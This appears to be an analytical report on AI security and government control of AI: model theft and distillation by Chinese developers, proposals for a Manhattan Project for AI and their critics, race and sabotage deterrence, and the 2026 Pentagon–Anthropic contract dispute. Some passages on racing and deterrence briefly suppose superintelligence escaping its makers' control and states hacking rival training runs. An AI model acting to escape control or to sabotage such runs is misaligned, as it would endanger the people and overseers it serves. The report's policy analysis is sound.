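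Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August. At the sentencing, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort." The theft was apparently feeble as a service to China, even though it was brazen as a theft from Google. Ding's case suggests that a fairly careless employee could keep taking a company's designs for a long time. It is less clear how much the designs were worth to a start-up, because a firm that wants to copy Google's chips needs a factory that can make them, and the United States restricts Chinese companies' use of the best factories.

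### Methods and code

Other companies have lost technical secrets in more ordinary ways. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had left Google's self-driving car project and later worked for Uber, pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing a confidential file about the project. A judge sentenced him to eighteen months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him before he had served any of it. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had read messages on an internal OpenAI forum in 2023, including discussions of how the company's technology worked. OpenAI had told its staff about the breach but not the public.

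Anthropic accidentally leaked confidential material twice in March 2026. It left a draft announcement of its unreleased Mythos model where outsiders could find it, and a few days later it included the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine update. The company blamed human error in both cases. Neither leak contained model weights, but rivals could study the code to see how Anthropic had built a successful product.

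Most of the secrets that AI companies lose probably leave with departing staff, which need not lead to a court case. California law voids most contracts that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers for a new laboratory and made one of them, Shengjia Zhao, its chief scientist. Copying files can lead to prosecution, as it did for Ding, but an employer can rarely prove that someone has used a remembered idea.

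RAND considers a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights because the information is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer" and many more people need it for their work. A company can let researchers use a model through a system that stops them from copying the terabyte file of weights, but it has to explain a method to the people who will apply it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a new model learns to give answers similar to those of an existing model, using weights of its own. AI Frontiers describes this misleadingly as partly reconstructing the original's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that are cheaper to run, and the dispute is about rivals doing it without permission. OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek used OpenAI's o1 model in this way to build R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025.

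In February 2026 Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed some 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and only 150,000 to DeepSeek. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has since said that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. It also reports that in September the NSA and other agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms.

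During the peer review of its 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek's researchers denied that they had trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included text written by other AI systems. Outsiders would find this account hard to check, because models trained on much of the same internet will sound somewhat alike anyway.

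If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, which is generous for a short answer but low for a long piece of reasoning, the total would be 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. A rival that distils at this scale still needs the chips to do nearly all of the initial training itself.

But a small amount of good text can make a large difference late in training. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, a twentieth of the number of exchanges in Anthropic's complaint, and trained a much smaller model from the Chinese company Alibaba on them. That model then solved 72.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, rewarding correct answers, it solved 47%.

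The distilled model closed most of the gap with its teacher on this test. DeepSeek concluded in its paper that going further would still require stronger underlying models and more large-scale training by trial and error. Distillation therefore seems most useful to a competent developer that is somewhat behind. It saves that developer from discovering how to produce good reasoning, but it doesn't supply chips or a strong model to start from. A distilled model can also overtake its teacher if the developer continues training it in other ways.

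Companies can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see why a model gave an answer. The only complete defence is to stop selling access, which would remove the income that pays for the next model.

### Why a short lag does not prove theft

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, finds that the best open Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was six to ten months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute. These figures cover only cybersecurity, and they understate the gap with any better models that companies have built but not released.

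A gap of months is roughly what one would expect even without theft, though some followers have probably gained from distillation. Developers everywhere read the same papers and can buy some of the same chips. A follower also knows which abilities are achievable, so it wastes less money on approaches that might lead nowhere. American companies often match each other's new abilities within months too, and few people take this alone as evidence of theft.

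Followers benefit from falling costs as well. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If this rate holds and the follower has access to the same improvements, the computing it needs after a lag of m months is

C = C₀ × 2^(−m/8)

where C₀ is what the leader used. After four months the follower needs 71% of the original amount, and after seven months 55%. A developer with a little over half of the leader's computing power could thus keep up at a distance of seven months by using generally available methods.

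This calculation cannot rule out theft. On these assumptions, a Chinese developer with only a tenth of the computing power should be more than two years behind. If it were only months behind, something other than computing power would have to explain it, perhaps distillation, stolen methods or better engineering. To tell these apart, investigators need account records, copied files or testimony, as they had in Ding's case.

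The lag also limits what a thief can gain. A rival that is six months behind saves roughly six months by stealing the current weights, less than the one to two years that spies probably saved the Soviet bomb programme. Six months could still matter a lot during a conflict, or if AI systems were speeding up their own development. Guarding a developer's weights also cannot keep a dangerous ability from spreading for long if others are about to publish equivalent ones.

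### What stricter secrecy would cost

Companies could protect their weights much better than they do. Rosen says this would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, checking suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the work. multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* says that security teams at AI companies are trying to improve protection without slowing development, which is understandable when a rival is a few months behind. If stricter rules slowed a company's research by 20%, after two years it would be nearly five months behind its original schedule, about as long as its lead over open models on the cybersecurity tests.

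The 20% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the effect at an AI company. Leo Szilard's claim that compartmentalisation delayed the atomic bomb by eighteen months was also a guess. But AI researchers depend heavily on sharing the results of many small experiments, so progress would probably slow somewhat if they could no longer see each other's work.

Background checks would be another difficulty. Standard government checks can take months or years, and AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China. The estimate is based on where researchers earned their first degrees and includes people who work in China, so the share at American companies is probably lower. It would still be high enough for a rule against foreign staff to do those companies serious harm. Anthropic had reason to worry about this in June 2026, when the Commerce Department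 required a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models.

Some researchers would leave. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers sent to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Los Alamos recruited more easily because the country was at war and no private company was offering physicists a fortune to build an atomic bomb.

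Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, says that these fears are exaggerated. Most people at an AI company do not need to read the full weights, so the harshest level 5 rules would apply only to small groups. He is probably right about the weights, but protecting training methods as well would mean restricting many more people, because most of the company's researchers work on those methods. Even then, the rules would do little to stop an authorised person from revealing secrets.

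After Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents in 2013, the agency began to require two people to approve sensitive actions and monitored staff for unusual behaviour, according to Anne Neuberger, its chief risk officer after the leak. AI companies could do much of this without moving their staff to a remote site. Such monitoring might have caught Ding earlier, though employees who work under constant suspicion may become less willing to report mistakes.

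Secrecy also reduces outside scrutiny. On the day of the Financial Times report, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to get access to AI developers' internal systems to check how capable and safe the models were. Each evaluator is another person who might leak something. A company or government that wanted perfect secrecy would keep them out, much as the Army kept Congress away from the Manhattan Project. The public would then have to trust the developer's own account of its models and security. Anthropic's complaint that RAND had judged it from outside shows how hard security is to assess without access.

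Companies have only a partial incentive to pay these costs. If a state stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, the developer would lose some business, but most of the harm would fall on other people. Neuberger told the Financial Times that the companies could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen thinks they would also need the government's help, including its classified assessments of what foreign hackers can do, which their security staff would need clearances to read.

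## Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AI

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies without the government's help. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays in which he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have a project to build superintelligence. A congressional commission recommended a similar project five months later. Critics have replied that the state doesn't need such a project, or that starting one could lead to war.

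### Aschenbrenner's forecast

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He says he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then founded a fund to invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do mental work at least as well as people. He therefore stood to gain if investors believed AGI was near.

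In one of the essays, *The Project*, he called his main claim a prediction, though he also thought a government project was the only sane option. His argument is roughly this:

- AI companies will build AGI by about 2027, and AGI will then automate AI research and soon produce superintelligence.
- Superintelligence will decide wars, so a lead of a few months could matter.
- Officials will grasp this once they see frightening demonstrations, such as AI that hacks critical systems or helps novices make biological weapons.
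- Private companies can't keep superintelligence from foreign spies, and nobody should trust their chief executives to command it.
- The US government will therefore take charge in some form by 2027 or 2028.

The forecast depends on all four premises. Someone who gave each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a 41% chance. A takeover could be more likely than that, because the government might also step in for other reasons. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected mainly to the expected date of AGI, which he thought rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

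Aschenbrenner expected the US government to react late and then all at once, as it had to Covid. In early March 2020 New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. His other example is the atomic bomb, on which the Uranium Committee did very little before the government committed to building it in 1941. He chose two cases in which the government eventually reacted on a huge scale, so they can't show how often it reacts that way.

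He thought the project might be a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the cloud companies, similar to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This is less like nationalisation than the project's critics often assume. The laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for chips and power. Allies would join under a pact like the one Roosevelt and Churchill signed at Quebec in 1943. Once the danger had passed, companies would go back to developing civilian uses.

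So far there is no public sign of such a merger, although President Trump named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. Aschenbrenner's deadline is one to two years away.

### Would locking up the laboratories work?

In another essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argued that only the government could vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and guard data centres like military bases. He added that the data centres that serve customers would need the same protection. He thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any AI laboratory, but it had put itself at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. A security expert told him that even if a company ran a crash programme to improve its security, China could probably steal its model weights if China made the theft its top priority.

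He worried even more about algorithmic secrets, because companies were already discovering the methods that would lead to AGI. Thousands of people had access to these secrets, though he thought only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. He pointed out that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But those firms do it without government help, so the example is a stronger argument for better security than for a state project. In a later study, RAND called algorithmic insights "far harder to contain" than weights.

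Aschenbrenner estimated that better methods reduce the computing needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly a factor of three. If a rival's methods are t years behind, it needs

A = 10^(0.5t)

times as much computing to get the same result. He thought good security could give American companies an advantage of 10 to 100 times. By his own estimate, that requires a lead in methods of two to four years. A lead of four months is worth only a factor of about 1.5.

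He had predicted that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, would be central to the next advance. OpenAI released o1, which relied heavily on this method, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 about four months later, in January 2025. OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of distillation, which means training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but nobody has shown that DeepSeek stole the method. If DeepSeek's researchers mostly worked it out themselves, moving OpenAI's staff to an isolated site in the desert would not have preserved the lead.

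Aschenbrenner's answer to people who say security would slow research is that progress at 90% speed is better than having everything stolen. Suppose that a rival working without theft progresses at a fraction f of the speed of an unrestricted American company. With a 10% slowdown, the American lead changes each year by

0.9 − f

years. If f is 0.7, the lead grows by about two and a half months a year. If f is 0.95, it shrinks slightly even though the rival steals nothing. Security may still be worthwhile, because a stolen model could wipe out the whole lead at once. But Aschenbrenner assumed that rivals would fall far behind if they couldn't steal, and the case of R1 makes this doubtful.

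### The commission's recommendation

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. In November 2024, the commission's first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. According to the commission's *Recommendations*, Congress should let the executive sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense should give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill defence orders for it before all others.

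The detailed proposals would therefore have the government direct the work by contract and compel supply, much as the Army got its graphite from National Carbon in 1942. They don't include state ownership, a secret laboratory or a new kind of classified information, so Wellerstein's complaint about people who want a Manhattan Project applies here. The commission kept the name and the funding but left out the secrecy that shaped the original. That may be sensible, but it makes the project less useful against the theft that worries Aschenbrenner.

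Critics also complained that the commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI. *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* describes the commission as generally hardline and says its recommendations "are often not acted upon". Some are, though. The same list called for ending the tariff exemption for small parcels, and President Trump ended it for Chinese goods in 2025. Congress has not set up the AGI programme.

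### Nationalisation from the left

Spencer Ackerman, a journalist who writes about the security services, wants state control for other reasons. He doesn't trust the people who own the companies, expects them to destroy many white-collar jobs, and points out that some of their own researchers think AI could kill everyone. He is also angry about a draft law that Anthropic supports. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if the model risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage.

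Many readers took Ackerman's first column on the subject for a proposal to bail out the AI companies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he explained that he had not known how much France paid the owners of the industries it nationalised in the 1980s. He wants the AI companies' owners to get nothing and suggests using the Defense Production Act to achieve this.

The law is a serious obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. The Defense Production Act once let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. When President Truman seized steel mills in 1952 without authority from Congress, the Supreme Court made him give them back. Even under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which went further than any proposal now before Congress, the government paid the owners of the property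 it took. Ackerman could reasonably reply that he is trying to change what the American left is willing to ask for, and that Congress can write new laws, but Congress could not avoid paying compensation by passing an ordinary law.

Ackerman also dislikes how closely AI companies already work with the security services, but nationalisation would remove the companies' owners and put the technology under the government that runs those services. Whether that would be an improvement depends on who controls the government and what limits Congress sets.

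### Does the state need the whole industry?

In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024) accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's premises but rejects his conclusion. Electricity is powerful, spread quickly and is essential to every modern army, but no government built a Manhattan Project for it. The same is true of steel, explosives and computers. Tabarrok argues that governments usually leave most of the supply chain open and guard the last few steps. A country that can generate electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the state controls so much of the process.

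Whether this applies to AI depends on which step is hard. Tabarrok thinks an AI model is a raw input, like electricity, and that an army can use it only after adding secret data and special software. The best reply is that such software is cheap, since a few engineers can write it in months, whereas training the model is very expensive. A government that wanted to deny the technology to a rival would therefore have to guard the model.

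The encryption discoveries of 2026 support the reply. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses of great military interest while testing general models they were developing anyway, and neither company needed a secret military version. In this case the general model was close to being the weapon, which is hard to reconcile with Tabarrok's comparison, though many other military uses probably do depend on secret data.

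Gibbons raises a related problem with the nuclear analogy. A nuclear weapon does harm when a government fires it, while an AI model can do harm after its owner releases it to the public and someone misuses it. Nuclear weapons have never been released to the public. Unlike General Groves, the officials running a government takeover of AI would have to decide whether to keep selling the models.

Convergence Analysis thinks soft nationalisation is more likely than a full takeover. Its main disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether the companies would stay separate, since he too expected contracts and a nominally private venture. Under soft nationalisation, a government could demand inspections, background checks and a veto over customers while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic as competitors, whereas Aschenbrenner expected it to merge them.

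### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known objection. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They imagine the government using the Defense Production Act to send AI chips to a compound in the desert that would be "easily observed by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack". They argue that many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and that China would not wait quietly for the United States to gain power over it or to lose control of an AI system that endangered everyone.

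They expect states to deter each other from trying. If one state started a project that threatened the others, its rivals could spy on it, disrupt its training runs by hacking, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already close to it.

Deterrence of this kind works only if states can see each other's projects and damage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that states can probably do both now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but warns that this could change. If a developer found a way to train equally capable models at small, scattered sites, a rival might not know what to attack.

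There is only partial historical precedent for attacking a rival's AI projects. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian enrichment sites in 2025. None of the target countries had nuclear weapons at the time. A strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, so hacking and other covert sabotage seem much more likely than bombing.

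The objection also largely applies to private projects, since China would have about as much reason to fear an American company on the verge of superintelligence as a government laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues write that companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". A government project would probably alarm rivals more because its purpose would be openly military. But Aschenbrenner expects attacks whoever runs the project, and thinks only the state can defend the data centres.

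### A race that defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, try to refute the case for a race to superintelligence using its own assumptions. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival. They argue that, on those assumptions, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. A technology able to defeat a superpower's army could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, a few officials would hold enough power to end democracy at home.

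Whether a state should race depends on how it ranks the outcomes. These scores, from 4 for the best to 1 for the worst, are only an illustration of Katzke and Futerman's view:

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the other state holds back, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. A state should hold back whenever p is above one half, so the choice depends on whether it can trust the other. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and recommend inspections that would let each state check on the other.

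Aschenbrenner would rank winning the race above a world in which nobody races, which swaps the payoffs of 4 and 3. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better by one point however likely the other state is to hold back. Inspections can't solve that problem unless there is also a punishment for cheating.

The main question is whether a state could win a race to superintelligence safely. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to two years would leave time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one to two months would not. But Katzke and Futerman point out that a rival is less likely to attack if it thinks it can still win, which requires a close race. A lead long enough to give a country time to be careful would therefore also give its rival a reason to attack. This seems to be the strongest argument against a deliberate race. It is weaker if superintelligence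 arrives gradually, because no single moment would decide the outcome, but then the argument for racing is weaker too.

They seem too optimistic about inspections. They say it would be easy to tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, but by 2026 companies were developing their most capable models to sell, using the same kinds of chips that serve ordinary customers. Inspectors would have to judge how large a training run was and what the developer wanted from it, which is harder than finding a secret compound.

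Chips are another source of danger. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into war.

### One project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, asked in 2024 whether Western countries should have a single AGI project. Merging the companies would stop them from racing each other, which might leave more time for safety, but a unified American project could frighten China into racing harder. A single project would have fewer sites to guard, though it would be a more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that one project would be worse, mainly because it would give too few people too much power. Several developers can partly check one another, and their customers can go elsewhere.

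Aschenbrenner makes nearly the opposite argument about power. He would rather rely on courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders than on chief executives, and he notes that OpenAI's unusual governance collapsed the first time anyone tested it. (The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.)

Presidential control of nuclear weapons makes Aschenbrenner's preference for a government "chain of command" less reassuring. Gibbons observes that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some members of Congress want to limit that power. Moving control of AI from a chief executive to the government could replace one person with another. Aschenbrenner did suggest that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders and that Congress should know about the project, unlike in the 1940s.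 Those safeguards would help, but the secrecy he wants would make it harder for Congress and the courts to use them.

A single project might also be slower. The best of several competing developers will usually be better managed than one the government has assembled from all of them, and a badly managed laboratory can waste a very large budget. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, warns that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a country more competitive. The Manhattan Project did keep some competition by pursuing several ways of making fissile material at once. A merged AI project could do the same, although its managers would have to resist pressure to choose one approach early.

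### How large would it be?

People were calling for a Manhattan Project for AI when funding for AI was small. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina describe one such call from a former official of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made just after the agency announced $2 billion for AI over five years.

Companies now spend far more than the Manhattan Project would cost if scaled to today's economy. The table uses an assumed American output of about $32 trillion in 2026. The capital spending figure is the total Tom's Hardware reported for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta after their first-quarter results.

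| | Share of US output | Equivalent in the 2026 economy |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak year | 0.4% of 1944 output | $128 billion |
| Manhattan Project, whole wartime cost | 0.8% of 1945 output | about $257 billion |
| Planned capital spending of four companies, 2026 | 2.3% | $725 billion |

Relative to the economy, four companies planned to spend nearly six times as much in one year as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. This somewhat overstates spending on AI in the United States, because the companies also build warehouses and ordinary cloud services and spend some of the money abroad, but it leaves out other AI developers. Even if only half the total went to AI in the United States, it would still be almost three times the Manhattan Project's peak by the same measure.

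In 1942 only the government would have paid for Oak Ridge. Investors are willing to pay for AI, but a state project could pool chips that competitors now use separately. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a national project spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks could carry out a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4. Epoch had earlier expected companies to reach that scale by about 2030, so the project would save around two or three years.

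The saving is probably smaller now, since the companies already spend more than Epoch assumed the state would. If the government merged four developers with equal numbers of chips, one training run could use four times as much computing as before. Epoch has found that the computing used to train the largest models grows by a factor of four to five each year, so the merger would bring progress forward by a little under one year. This gain could happen only once, and it would require taking chips away from paying customers. The state would gain less from pooling chips than the Army did from building an industry that didn't exist.

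### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to an official Manhattan Project for AI is the much more modest Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by order on 24 November 2025. He described it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order told the Department of Energy, which inherited Los Alamos and Oak Ridge from the wartime project, to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories so that AI could help with research on subjects such as fusion, new materials and medicine.

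The mission aims to use AI for science, whereas Aschenbrenner and the commission want the government to build AGI. It relies on companies that keep their own models and staff. In December 2025 the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The order called for rules to vet outside users and to protect data and the companies' trade secrets. The department's first funding announcement for the mission was for about $320 million, roughly what the four large companies together planned to spend every four hours in 2026.

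The government has therefore used the Manhattan Project's name without taking over any developer. Partnerships like these could still make a later takeover easier, because officials learn how the companies work and the companies get used to government security rules. There is little evidence that anyone designed the mission for this purpose.

### Government shares in AI companies

A government could own part of the AI companies without running them. In 2026, Sam Altman reportedly suggested a 5% public stake in each leading AI company. He had made a similar proposal in 2021, when he suggested that large companies pay an annual tax in shares to a fund that would distribute money to every adult. He therefore seems to be interested in public stakes mostly as a way to share AI's profits with the public.

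A 5% stake in a company worth $1 trillion is worth $50 billion. Such a stake would give the government little control, but it would also give it a reason to want the share price to rise, which could make officials reluctant to delay a profitable but dangerous model.

Government support for the companies can also look like a bailout. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the loans that pay for data centres. After public criticism, she withdrew the remark, Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, ruled out a federal bailout. Suspicion of a bailout is probably one reason Ackerman's readers misunderstood him.

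Special rights can matter more than the size of a stake, as with the golden share in US Steel. Chinese state bodies own 1% of important subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and the ByteDance stake came with one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board. These shares are only a small part of the Chinese government's power over companies, because it can also give orders to those in which it owns nothing.

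### Is China running a state project?

Both Aschenbrenner and the commission based much of their case on competition with China. The Chinese government controls its AI companies in several ways. It decides which chatbots may be released to the public, pays for chip factories through state funds, and has pressed companies to use Chinese chips. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, but that technical problems had forced the company back to Nvidia's. In September the newspaper reported that regulators had told the largest technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.

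Chinese officials have also tried to keep valuable people at home. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that they had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that the travelers might reveal secrets. The Information reported around the same time that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry opened a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore.

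These measures resemble the Army's restrictions on its atomic scientists, but they are weaker evidence of a Manhattan Project than they may seem. A government might restrict travel because it fears that the United States will arrest or recruit its researchers. The reports also rely largely on unnamed sources and don't show that officials choose what the researchers work on.

The main evidence against a secret central project is that Chinese developers publish so much of their work. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI have all released open-weight models, and DeepSeek published its training methods in detail. They also compete with each other for staff, customers and scarce chips. A government that had merged its best laboratories and wanted to hide their progress would probably not allow either.

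In 1942 Georgy Flerov inferred that the United States had a bomb project because relevant articles had stopped appearing. Someone who applied his test to AI would suspect the United States more than China, because the leading American companies have mostly stopped publishing their important methods. They stopped for commercial reasons, so the test can easily mislead. It could also miss a real project, since China could let its companies publish while a smaller group worked in secret, and a company that releases one model may be keeping a better one.

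For now, the public evidence fits a state that directs and restricts private companies better than one that has taken over their research. China could take over this research faster than the United States, because its companies are much less likely to stop the government in court. A ban on open-weight releases, or the transfer of researchers from rival companies to one site, would be much stronger evidence of a state project than the travel limits.

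## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to supply its Claude models on the military's terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon barred it from military supply chains. Two courts have since disagreed about whether the ban was legal. Neither has ruled on whether the government could have forced Anthropic to comply.

### The contract and the two limits

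American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawing on emails between the two sides. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after eighteen months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Military users got special models with fewer restrictions than ordinary customers faced, and could, for example, use Claude for offensive hacking. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

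In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI allow any lawful use.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave a different reason for each limit. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He objected to surveillance because he thought the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

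A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either use, according to the radio station WFMD. So the two sides were mostly arguing about who decides which uses are allowed. The Pentagon argues that a commander can't rely on a tool whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is strong. Officers already have to obey the law, and unlike Anthropic, they answer to elected officials.

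Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. It offered to help with the switch. Both positions seem reasonable, and the dispute would normally have ended with a cancelled contract.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

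Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. They aren't completely contradictory, since a government can need a product and distrust its maker, but it is hard to see why the Pentagon would order a model from a company it really suspected of planning sabotage.

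At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, based on a four-page memo Michael had written the day before. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

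### What the Defense Production Act allows

The first part of the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president two powers over private companies. He can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government pays for what it gets, and anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

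Most uses of the Act are routine. The Pentagon places around 300,000 priority orders a year, and suppliers rarely object. Presidents also use it in emergencies. In 2001 Clinton and then Bush made gas companies keep supplying a nearly bankrupt California utility. In 2020 Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it was already preparing to do, and in 2022 Biden made suppliers send ingredients to infant formula makers before other customers. The government has seldom used the allocation power since the Korean War.

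Hegseth's threat could have meant any of three things:

- **Supplying the existing Claude without limits on its use.** The government could argue that Anthropic already sold this product to the military and that a usage policy is only a term of sale. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale", and both limits had been in Anthropic's military terms from the start. The government could reply that its allocation power is broader, or change the rules.
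- **Retraining Claude so that it refused less.** The rules also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic would say that a retrained model was a new product. It could add that deciding what a model will say is a form of speech, which the government may not compel. The courts have not settled that question.
- **Handing over the weights for good.** The Act covers products and related technical information, but a permanent transfer would look much like requisitioning, which the Act no longer allows.

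The first demand seems to have had a fair chance in court, and the other two a much smaller one. The first would also have been easy to carry out. The Pentagon was already running Claude on systems where Anthropic couldn't see users' requests, change the model or switch it off, so Anthropic's two limits were only promises in a contract. The government mainly needed permission to ignore them, unless the model itself refused.

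Compulsion would have worked less well over time. A deployed model doesn't change, and Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. In 1942 the government could commandeer National Carbon's furnaces and get the graphite it wanted. It could make Anthropic deliver its current model in much the same way, but would struggle to make unwilling researchers build a good successor, especially if they could leave for a competitor.

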